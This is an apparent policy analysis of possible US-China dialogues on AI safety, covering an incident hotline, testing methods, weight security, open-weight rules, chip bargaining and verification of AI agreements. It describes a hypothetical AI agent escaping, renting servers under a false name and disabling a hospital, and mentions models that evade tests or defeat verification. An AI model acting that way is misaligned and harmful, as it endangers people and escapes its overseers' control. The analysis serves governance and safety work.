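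A very large lead might still persuade the follower to give up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to race for them, partly because everyone can see how far behind they would start. But China has its own chipmakers, several capable laboratories and a reasonable hope of catching up, so it seems more likely to respond to a widening gap as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

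## What talks on securing AI systems could cover

With a lead of six to eight months, the United States can easily sign agreements that don't reduce its lead, and most proposals for talks on securing AI systems are for such agreements. The simplest is an emergency contact between the two governments. More demanding proposals would set rules for how companies guard their models or when they may publish them, and a few would limit AI development itself.

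Two papers from 2025 help in judging which subjects would be easiest to discuss. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. They found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable, moderate agreement about dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and testing, and weak agreement about disclosing information or restricting inputs such as computing power. They gathered the documents in April 2024, and many of the American passages come from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. They also acknowledge that agreement between documents doesn't show where a dialogue would do the most good.

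Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered whether cooperation could speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. The 22 researchers judged these risks to be lower for shared protocols and work on verification than for shared infrastructure and testing. By their reckoning, rules for reporting incidents and guarding model weights should be easier to discuss than tests for dangerous abilities.

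### An incident channel

Each government would promise to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its country's models. Bessent described this as the purpose of the planned channel, according to EconoTimes. Such warnings would mainly lower the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

The two governments can only tell each other about AI incidents they know of. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which gives China a head start. Without a similar requirement in the United States, an American official might first learn about an escaped AI agent from the news.

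The governments would then need a threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The difference matters because models now overstep their limits fairly often. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot, many of which would probably meet Triolo's standard but not Chan's.

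A low threshold for reporting security incidents to each other would give both governments early warning, but every notice would reveal a security failure to a rival. If the threshold is high, the first notice may arrive after the damage is done. The governments could use both, sending a regular summary of break-ins and calling immediately when an AI agent reaches a hospital, a power grid or a military network.

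Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes, rents servers under a false name and disables the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. With a working channel, the next few hours might go like this:

1. The hospital turns ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in Virginia and suspect an American attack.
2. The company discovers that the agent has escaped. American law gives it a few hours to tell the government, even if it doesn't yet know what went wrong.
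3. A duty officer in Washington sees that the agent has reached a hospital and sends Beijing a notice. It gives the time of the escape, the addresses the agent is using, signs by which the hospital can recognise it, and what the company has done to stop it.
4. A technician in Beijing checks the notice against the hospital's logs and asks the Americans to shut down two more servers.
5. The company does so, and the traffic stops.

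Beijing would have no particular reason to believe a bare statement that nobody in Washington ordered the attack. But it could check the addresses and times, and a notice that helps the hospital recover is better evidence of an accident than a denial two days later. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that without a channel, it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

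The American officer would leave out the model's weights and how the company trained it, and Beijing would leave out the layout of the hospital's network. An unknown flaw in widely used software would be harder to handle. If the agent got in through one, describing it would help the hospital but also show Chinese hackers a way into American hospitals until the software's maker repaired it. The officer could instead tell the hospital which program to disconnect and leave the maker to send the repair to everyone. Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information.

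The fourth step requires a technician, since a diplomat could not do the work. Triolo expects the countries to use dedicated technical staff, perhaps at their existing AI safety institutions. Xiao notes that companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have the authority, and suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. The technicians would also need a fast way to alert their countries' leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure.

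If a Chinese agent disabled an American hospital, Beijing might hesitate to report it because the notice could become evidence for sanctions. Washington is threatening to sanction Chinese AI companies, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. The governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of fault, but Congress could ignore that agreement. If a criminal in a third country ran the agent on a downloaded model, no company could report it, and the two governments could use the channel only to tell each other that they were investigating too.

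Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" instead of negotiating what each side must disclose, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They could begin with incidents that are already public, and the break-in at Hugging Face would suit this well. Xiao reports that an open model from Z.ai helped to contain it, so both countries have something to contribute.

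### A shared vocabulary and agreed danger signs

Officials can't report incidents reliably until they agree on what counts as one. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The two governments could promise to use common definitions, as Liu Chong proposes, and to treat certain test results as warnings.

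The United States and China already agree on the broad categories of risk. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a 2023 summit in Britain. The passage quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) covers both deliberate misuse and problems of control. Scientists from the two countries, meeting unofficially, have gone further, proposing "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators.

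The details of testing are harder to agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state think tank tested models on hazardous chemicals but counted this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The test in the American documents was how much a model would add to what a weapon maker could already learn online. Both governments could truthfully say they had tested for chemical risks, even though a model that refused to discuss nerve gas but helped with each innocent-looking step in making it could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

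A danger sign also has to lead to some action, and the more action it requires, the more it resembles a limit on AI. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious until the two sides trust each other more. A reasonable first step would be to require only that each side notify the other. If a model copied itself to another computer in an agreed test, its developer would tell its own government, which would tell the other government.

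Xiao would add protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither side considers acceptable. Listing hospitals would settle in advance part of the threshold for the incident channel. But a list would also restrict the governments' own hackers, and neither military is likely to give up useful targets easily.

### Exchanging methods for testing models

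Bessent expects the two governments to tell each other how they look for dangerous abilities in a model before a company releases it. They would not have to share the results or the models. Better tests would lower the risk of accidents and loss of control if companies used them.

Sheehan suggests discussing models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models. Sandboxes are probably the best place to start, because companies in both countries had trouble containing their models in 2026 and a stronger sandbox does not make the model inside it more capable.

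Other tests are riskier to share. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they find can improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some developers have since built this into their systems. Developers can also train a model to score higher on a test, so a hacking test could help a laboratory build a model that is better at hacking.

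As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but it makes sense to accept a small gain in a rival's capability in return for a large gain in safety. When a technique is too sensitive, Sheehan would discuss only the general approach.

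Under that rule, American officials could explain how to tell whether a model has seen the test questions in training. They would withhold their best methods for getting a model to hack and their detailed questions about pathogens. Unfortunately, they have the most to gain from China testing better for biological misuse. General advice, such as testing a model after removing its refusals, might still help.

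China probably won't get access to the strongest American models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and that Triolo considers such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Even meetings between researchers can be difficult, because some fear that attending will make later travel harder. Xiao therefore recommends holding some meetings online or in third countries.

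### Human control over nuclear and military decisions

The promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons is meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war. It required little of either government, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated only over when and how to announce it.

The promise does not cover what the person deciding can know. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's account of the situation would still make the decision but could hardly question that account. Xiao warns that the other side could mistake an AI system's false warning or misclassification for deliberate hostility. A stronger promise would guarantee that leaders also see at least one source of warning that no AI system has interpreted. The two governments could discuss this without describing their radars.

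The military understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen needs more work, because "major" is as unclear as "involved". A military hacking agent might shut down a hospital by taking thousands of small steps through a network, none of which is a major operation on its own.

Negotiators could avoid these words by listing particular acts. Each government might promise that only officers of a named rank can order an attack on a crewed ship, an early-warning satellite or a nuclear command network, and that no AI system may start such an attack on its own. Both militaries would probably resist if they expected to fight faster than their officers could decide. Neither could easily check whether the other followed the rule during a war, but officers would at least have a rule to train with.

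### Protecting model weights from theft

To keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, each government could require its developers to guard their models' weights to an agreed standard. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offers a scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
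| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

SL3 is the natural target for talks about non-state actors. To meet it, a company would keep few copies of the weights, give few employees access to them, and limit how much data can leave its network at once. It would also watch for insiders who might sell a copy.

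Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft in both countries. A Chinese industry report mentioned it in 2021, and a Chinese standards body has told companies to separate the systems that train models from those that serve customers. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that part of the official dialogue cover keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on encryption and on hardware for protecting model weights. Countries already share encryption standards while building their own secure systems.

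Each government's spies are among the most serious theft threats to the other country's AI companies. The United States has little reason to help Chinese companies reach SL4 or SL5, since that would mostly protect them from American intelligence. Even SL3 would make spying harder, because measures against an employee who sells model weights to a criminal gang also work against one who passes them to a foreign government.

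The leader may regret helping its rival tighten security, because that would make the rival harder to spy on. The United States would like to know how close China is to a dangerous ability, and whether a Chinese laboratory is doing something reckless. But spies have other ways to find out, such as recruiting people who know the plans or watching where the chips go. Nobody can get a stolen model back from a terrorist group. At SL3, the United States would probably gain more from the extra protection than it would lose in intelligence.

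Security standards don't help when a company publishes the weights itself. They also don't stop distillation, because a copier needs only an account. They would matter more if China published fewer of its best models. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that Chinese officials have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some advanced models, including unreleased ones.

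### Conditions for publishing model weights

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper think open-weight models are an unusually good subject for talks between the two countries. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), they point out that researchers anywhere can download such a model and check whether it meets a standard, without trusting the other government or inspecting its data centres. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a disaster caused by one open model could turn the public against all of them.

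They propose a technical working group that could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. Before publishing such a model, a company might have to test whether it helps people hack or make biological weapons. The tests would have to include versions with the refusals removed and with some extra training because, as Loke and Casper note, people can adapt open models for harm cheaply and quickly. If a model did badly, the company could keep the weights private and sell access until it fixed the problem.

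This would lower the risk of misuse more directly than the other subjects would. But outsiders could check the model only after publication, when the company could no longer take it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of the problem. Checking afterwards would still expose a company that had skipped its tests, but someone would have to see the test results before release to prevent the first mistake.

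The framework applies only to models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk, to avoid burdening the many smaller open models. This makes sense, but a negotiator should base the threshold on what a model can do rather than on how close it is to the frontier. If the frontier moved quickly, a Chinese model a year behind might fall outside the framework's definition and still be able to guide someone through making a pathogen.

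The main obstacle is that the conditions would mostly affect Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on open models as a disguised way of holding China back. They would limit talks to making these models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem. They add that Washington doesn't restrict American open models and officially encourages them. Hsu wants the United States to build many more open models, so a common standard would have to bind American companies too. That might make the standard easier for Beijing to accept, particularly if it is already considering restrictions for its own reasons.

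### Where securing becomes limiting

Both rivals can benefit from securing AI systems, because each is safer when the other's models don't escape or fall into criminals' hands. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Neither side had to give up warheads to use the locks, whereas a limit on warheads would have made each ask who was giving up more.

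Making a system safer may lead its owner to use it more boldly. RAND notes that American officials did not share the locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. If American advice made Chinese AI more reliable, China's military might likewise put it in charge of more tasks.

A security rule limits AI capability when nobody knows how to meet it. Suppose the two countries agreed not to run any agent that could break out of its sandbox. If developers could build a strong enough sandbox, the rule might delay them by a few weeks. If they could not, it would cap capability and let Chinese companies catch up. Negotiators could reduce this danger by agreeing to review the rule after, say, six months.

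The same rule can also burden one side more. Suppose a set of safety tests occupies 1,000 chips for a month. An American company with 100,000 chips would give up 1% of its capacity. A Chinese company with one-sixteenth as many, the Institute for Progress's rough estimate of the gap, would give up 16%. The Chinese government might therefore see the tests as a limit, even if the American government considers them a neutral precaution. Negotiators could ease the burden by requiring fewer tests for less dangerous models.

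### Limits on the pace or scale of development

MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. That would suit the United States, but China seems to have little reason to accept the larger share of the constraints.

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI has proposed a much stricter treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Without the ban, the cap would gradually lose its effect as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Such a treaty would reduce the risk of loss of control more than any of the security measures, since it would not depend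 on developers learning to control very powerful systems. The team concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes that the two countries jointly set up and run the world's best AI research laboratory. This would address the commitment problem, because both would get the most powerful systems at the same time and neither would have to trust a stronger rival's promises. But the United States would have to give up its lead, which most supporters of talks want it to keep.

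Neither plan has much chance at the moment. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also said that arms control is not a suitable framework for now. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations would need. He would start with standards and guidelines. The documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared also showed only weak agreement about restricting data or computing power.

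### Whether to bargain over chips and distillation

Sheehan rules out trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and add that Washington, likewise, should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire wants tighter controls but thinks they need not prevent cooperation on safety if the talks exclude export controls.

The argument for including chips is that the United States has little else that China wants. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, though she does not ask for chips. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* goes much further, because the leader shares other technology with a follower that gives up a dangerous one.

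The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. China has its own reasons to want an incident channel, better tests and protection against theft, so offering concessions for its help would make little sense and might teach Beijing to demand them for everything. Restrictions on open-weight models would drive users away from Chinese companies, and a limit on development could keep China from catching up, so Beijing would want something in return for either. If Washington refuses to offer anything on chips, it will probably make progress only on the less demanding subjects.

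Even then, chips would be an awkward thing to offer in return. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they may already buy, and Washington doesn't want to sell them anything better. The United States also couldn't take the chips back if Beijing later broke its promise. Delaying a new restriction would be safer, because the United States could end the delay at any time. It made a similar concession in the 2025 trade deal by postponing a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies.

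Some American officials want to discuss distillation, which is partly a safety issue because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But if the Americans raise it, the Chinese could fairly raise chip controls, and the two subjects could easily take up the whole meeting. It would be more consistent to leave both to the trade talks that Bessent and He Lifeng already lead. The safety talks could still cover how criminals use false accounts to get help from AI models, since companies in both countries have reason to stop this.

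## What the leader would have to reveal

Talks could shrink the United States' lead even if it never sold China another chip. American experts might explain a safety technique that also helps Chinese companies build better models. If an agreement required inspections, Chinese inspectors in American data centres might learn things unrelated to it. American officials faced both dangers with nuclear weapons.

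### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links, which the United States described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Their forerunners were simple mechanical combination locks. The American military long resisted the idea because commanders feared losing their independence and because a faulty lock could disable a warhead in a crisis. But the locks proved useful in Europe. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, parts of which Soviet forces would probably have overrun early in a war. The locks let the United States spread these weapons more widely, making them harder to capture or destroy all at once, while still controlling their use.

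American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, apparently hoping that Moscow would follow. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a 2024 history by Jeffrey Ding, say the designs the United States shared were basic.

China asked for similar help in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. By then the locks were far more sophisticated, and officials feared that explaining them would tell Chinese engineers too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not share the locks. One reason was the worry that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had them. Another was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts what the United States can do for a country the treaty does not recognise as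 a nuclear power. Pakistani officials also suspected that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

RAND attributes much of the difference to earlier contact between experts. The history matches RAND's account of who received the locks, but it suggests that the technology mattered at least as much as the contacts. A combination lock was easy to explain safely in 1962, but explaining a modern lock in the 1990s would have revealed just as much even if American and Chinese experts had known each other for decades.

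If AI is similar, the leader would reveal the least by sharing a safety technique early, while it is still a general idea that an expert can explain without describing the inside of a particular model. A Chinese company would probably also share Pakistan's suspicion and hesitate to install monitoring software from an American laboratory.

### Safety research that improves models

Safety research often makes an AI model better, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that get higher ratings. Developers use this to make models refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models more useful to customers. As RAND points out, the method works for whatever values the raters hold, including Communist Party ideology.

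RAND also gives the examples of hacking tests and interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers mostly want evidence that the model is safe, but a few of their discoveries have led to more efficient designs. A company short of chips gains more from efficiency than one with plenty, so sharing this research could help China in particular.

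Talks would add little to what China knows about training models with human feedback, because American researchers published the method years ago and Chinese companies already use it. Sharing hacking tests is risky, but officials can at least see the risk beforehand. The risk of sharing interpretability research is the hardest to judge, because nobody knows in advance which discovery will lead to a better design.

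Chinese researchers would probably find most of these techniques eventually anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster. The same reasoning also supports sharing, because at that pace, a few months in which Chinese laboratories lacked a safety technique could matter too.

### Measuring the gain in safety

To apply Sheehan's rule of 25% safer for 2% more capable, someone would have to measure both numbers.

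Safety is harder to measure. Suppose a technique reduces the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed from 8% to 6%. By that measure, the model is 25% safer. But if each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times gets through with probability 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%, without the technique and 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, with it. By this second measure, the model is only about 12.5% safer. Capability could also rise by only 2% on average but by much more in one dangerous skill, such as hacking.

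The company that developed a technique knows the most about it but has a commercial reason to keep it secret, so government testers such as CAISI and AISI would be better judges of what a Chinese company would gain from it. They could test a Chinese open-weight model before and after applying the technique, which would give a rough measure of the gain without exposing any American model. They would miss slower effects, such as an interpretability discovery that inspires a better design two years later.

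### Research that rivals can share

The shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as low-risk mostly record what both sides already know. Their main risk is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

Verification research is also fairly safe, because the methods it produces usually confirm a claim that someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not make the resulting model better. However, one partner could hide a flaw in a jointly designed system and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

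Shared infrastructure is riskier. If the two countries built a computing cluster for safety research, either could try to tamper with it or use it for something else. Tests of dangerous abilities carry the risks described earlier, but Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for tests of the systems that supervise a model while it works. Two laboratories could compare how reliably their monitoring software detects an agent trying to break into another computer, without making either laboratory's agent more capable.

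They rank these areas by risk and leave the benefits to later research, so cooperation on a subject near the top of their list might still achieve little. Some of this sharing also happens without the governments. In their data on AI safety papers, China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although most American work has no foreign co-authors. Officials estimating what a dialogue would reveal should therefore exclude what Chinese researchers can already learn from American colleagues and published papers.

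### Why inspection can expose too much

An agreement to limit weapons works only if each side has a good chance of catching the other cheating, and letting inspectors in is often the surest way to do that. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to endanger the country they inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

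In their model, one state could secretly build new weapons and the other tries to find out. If both states care about the next period almost as much as the present one, the condition for keeping a deal without inspectors is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' total gain from having a deal, which is the most that one could offer the other for keeping it. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is what a state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

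Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10%, G is 450 and k is 5, so the state expects to gain λG − k = 40 by cheating. Without inspectors, the other state relies on spies, who have a 20% chance of detecting the programme. Inspectors raise that chance to 50%, but they may also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Their government would then need a larger share of the gains to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward the inspected state.

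| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Gains left as a reward | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies only | 20% | 100 | 28 | No |
| Inspectors who learn nothing else | 50% | 100 | 55 | Yes |
| Inspectors who learn a few secrets | 50% | 80 | 44 | Yes |
| Inspectors who learn many secrets | 50% | 60 | 33 | No |

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted to look for weapons programmes in Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office whose job was to conceal such programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also ran his personal security. The United States was then helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and that senior officials in Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Beijing could make the same mistake if an American laboratory turned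 inspectors away to protect its trade secrets.

Negotiators can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting things that are visible from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit air forces, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military aircraft and only inspectors could have detected this. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of military supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

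AI raises both kinds of problem. A large data centre is about as easy to see as a battleship under construction, but an outsider can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a military model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that governments may want to limit the military uses of a technology without giving up the valuable civilian ones.

Careful design can make inspections less revealing. In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms, because they might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The two sides settled for more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

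The country that is ahead in AI will usually have more secrets worth stealing, so it has more reason to insist on such designs. But the country behind would risk exposing secrets too. American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory, for example, might learn how it manages with so few chips.

### Counting chips and data centres

To check a limit on AI development, inspectors would have to find out whether the other side has described its declared work accurately and whether it is doing work it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions. It is a RAND working paper based on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, and it had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

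Outsiders can already find many of the largest data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate facilities holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large and visible sites, so a government that searched seriously would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

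Counting data centres reveals where they are and roughly how much computing power each side has, but not how anyone designs a model. That should do the United States little harm, since journalists and researchers can already find much of this information. A complete list would be more sensitive, because it could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage.

Satellite detection works best for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a forbidden training run needed 100,000 such chips, the data centre would use about 100 megawatts and be hard to miss. If better training methods cut the requirement to 1,000 chips, the data centre would need only about one megawatt and might look like any other building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden facilities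 to fail before other kinds of check do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because hidden data centres are so hard to find. New chips are easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a known data centre.

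That would not take a scientific breakthrough, but every chipmaker would have to cooperate, including Huawei and its suppliers. China would have to let foreigners count the output of an industry it is building partly to escape American control. Tracking new chips would also miss those already installed.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how companies use them. A fairly simple check would use the records of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would show whether a foreign cloud company was giving restricted customers more computing power than American rules allowed. The company would calculate each customer's use as follows:

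computing power used = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second and the customer uses 40% of that capacity, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The audit compares such figures with billing records and logs of which customers used which chips. It reveals who is buying computing power, which is commercially sensitive, but not how customers build their models.

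These audits could begin fairly soon, but because they depend on honest records, they would suit an American export rule better than a treaty with China. Under the proposal, cloud companies would report twice a year, so a 90-day training run could begin and end between reports.

On-site inspectors could compare the records with the actual machines, but they would also see equipment and security arrangements that a company would rather hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as feasible today, though it notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which include destroying sample chips to examine them and watching continuously for deception, are not yet practical.

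Equipment outside the chips could monitor them more closely than visiting inspectors could. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a small part of it on a separate computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. They would then add up all the declared work and compare it with the electricity used. If the declared work explained only 70% of the electricity, they would ask about the rest.

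*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also restrict how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange a lot of data, so slower connections would help inspectors distinguish forbidden training from permitted everyday use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a cluster at its connection to the outside world instead of inspecting each chip. It does not address hidden clusters or how to decide which work to allow.

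In principle, such equipment could report only whether the declarations were accurate and keep the model and its training data confidential, much like the sensor at the missile factory. But Baker and colleagues list several unsolved technical problems, including how to build tamper-proof sensors and enclosures. Companies could add some of the devices to their existing chips rather than replace them.

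Secure hardware would put the monitoring inside the chip, which could keep a protected record of its work for someone to check later without seeing the model. Some of the necessary security features are already common, because companies use them to keep customers' data private. Such chips could give inspectors a more complete picture than any other method, so a flaw in them could also expose the most information. Each country would also worry, as Pakistan did about American locks, that the other had put a secret function in the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could get around both the chips and the external devices.

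It is much easier to check that a data centre is off than to check what kind of training it is running. An inspector who sees that the power supply is disconnected doesn't need to know anything about the models. So a full pause at known sites would reveal less than a limit on certain kinds of training. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. But companies would lose all the other work those chips do, and if both countries shut down everything, the United States would lose far more computing power than China.

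### Relying on people

The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed for American companies could notice what a power meter can't, such as a team skipping a safety test or ignoring a dangerous result. They would also see the most, possibly including training methods and unreleased models. Embedding evaluators requires no new technology, so companies could start with evaluators from their own country.

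An American evaluator at OpenAI would give Beijing little assurance, and Washington would not accept a Chinese one. One way around this is an audit whose results another party can verify for itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure test environments that keep the test questions private. With further development, these might let a laboratory prove that its model had passed a test without handing over the model or seeing the questions. Nobody has shown that this would work between two hostile governments.

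Whistleblowers can report hidden projects as well as broken rules. A whistleblower programme can limit what they disclose and keep their reports out of the press, so an honest laboratory need not reveal much. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use. They also suggest interviewing staff, because people who are hiding a project may contradict one another. Both methods depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie. These methods would probably work better in the United States, where employees face less danger if they speak up.

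A single informant can still make a large difference. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspectors discovered most of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Nobody could have planned on his defection, and the United States had spent years not knowing what it had missed.

Spies and intercepted messages can help with every part of the problem, and a government can use them without permission and without opening its own laboratories. Both countries already use them. But intelligence may be wrong, and a government that accuses its rival of cheating may have to reveal how it found out. American officials might therefore keep quiet about a violation to protect a source in a Chinese laboratory. Other countries would also struggle to judge whether an accusation was true.

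Advanced AI could weaken any of these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very hard to design checks that work against a highly capable AI system trying to defeat them. Methods that depend on people are available sooner but are less certain. The more precise technical methods need early research because they take years to develop, and the countries may not have that long.

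### Which agreements need checking

How much checking an agreement needs depends mainly on what either side could gain by breaking it in secret.

| Agreement | Gain from breaking it secretly | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Very little | None needed |
| Guarding model weights against criminals | Lower security costs, but more risk of theft | None needed |
| Incident channel | Avoiding embarrassment or sanctions | None needed to start; intelligence can test it later |
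| Tests before publishing model weights | Earlier release and more users | Anyone can test the published model |
| Tests of models that a company keeps private | Time, and freedom to use a dangerous model | Embedded evaluators or verifiable audits |
| Cap on computing power or a pause | Possibly a lasting lead | Chip tracking, workload checks and a search for hidden data centres |

Both governments would mostly keep the agreements at the top of the table out of self-interest. A government that lets criminals steal its companies' models endangers its own people, whether or not its rival finds out. These agreements can achieve less than hoped, but they do not require the United States to open its data centres to inspection.

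Without inspections, a channel for reporting AI incidents could miss some that a government has a reason to hide, but it would still be worth having.

Outsiders can't check whether a company tested a model properly until the model's weights are public. The risk of being caught later might still deter a company from testing poorly if it expects to publish more models and wants customers to trust it.

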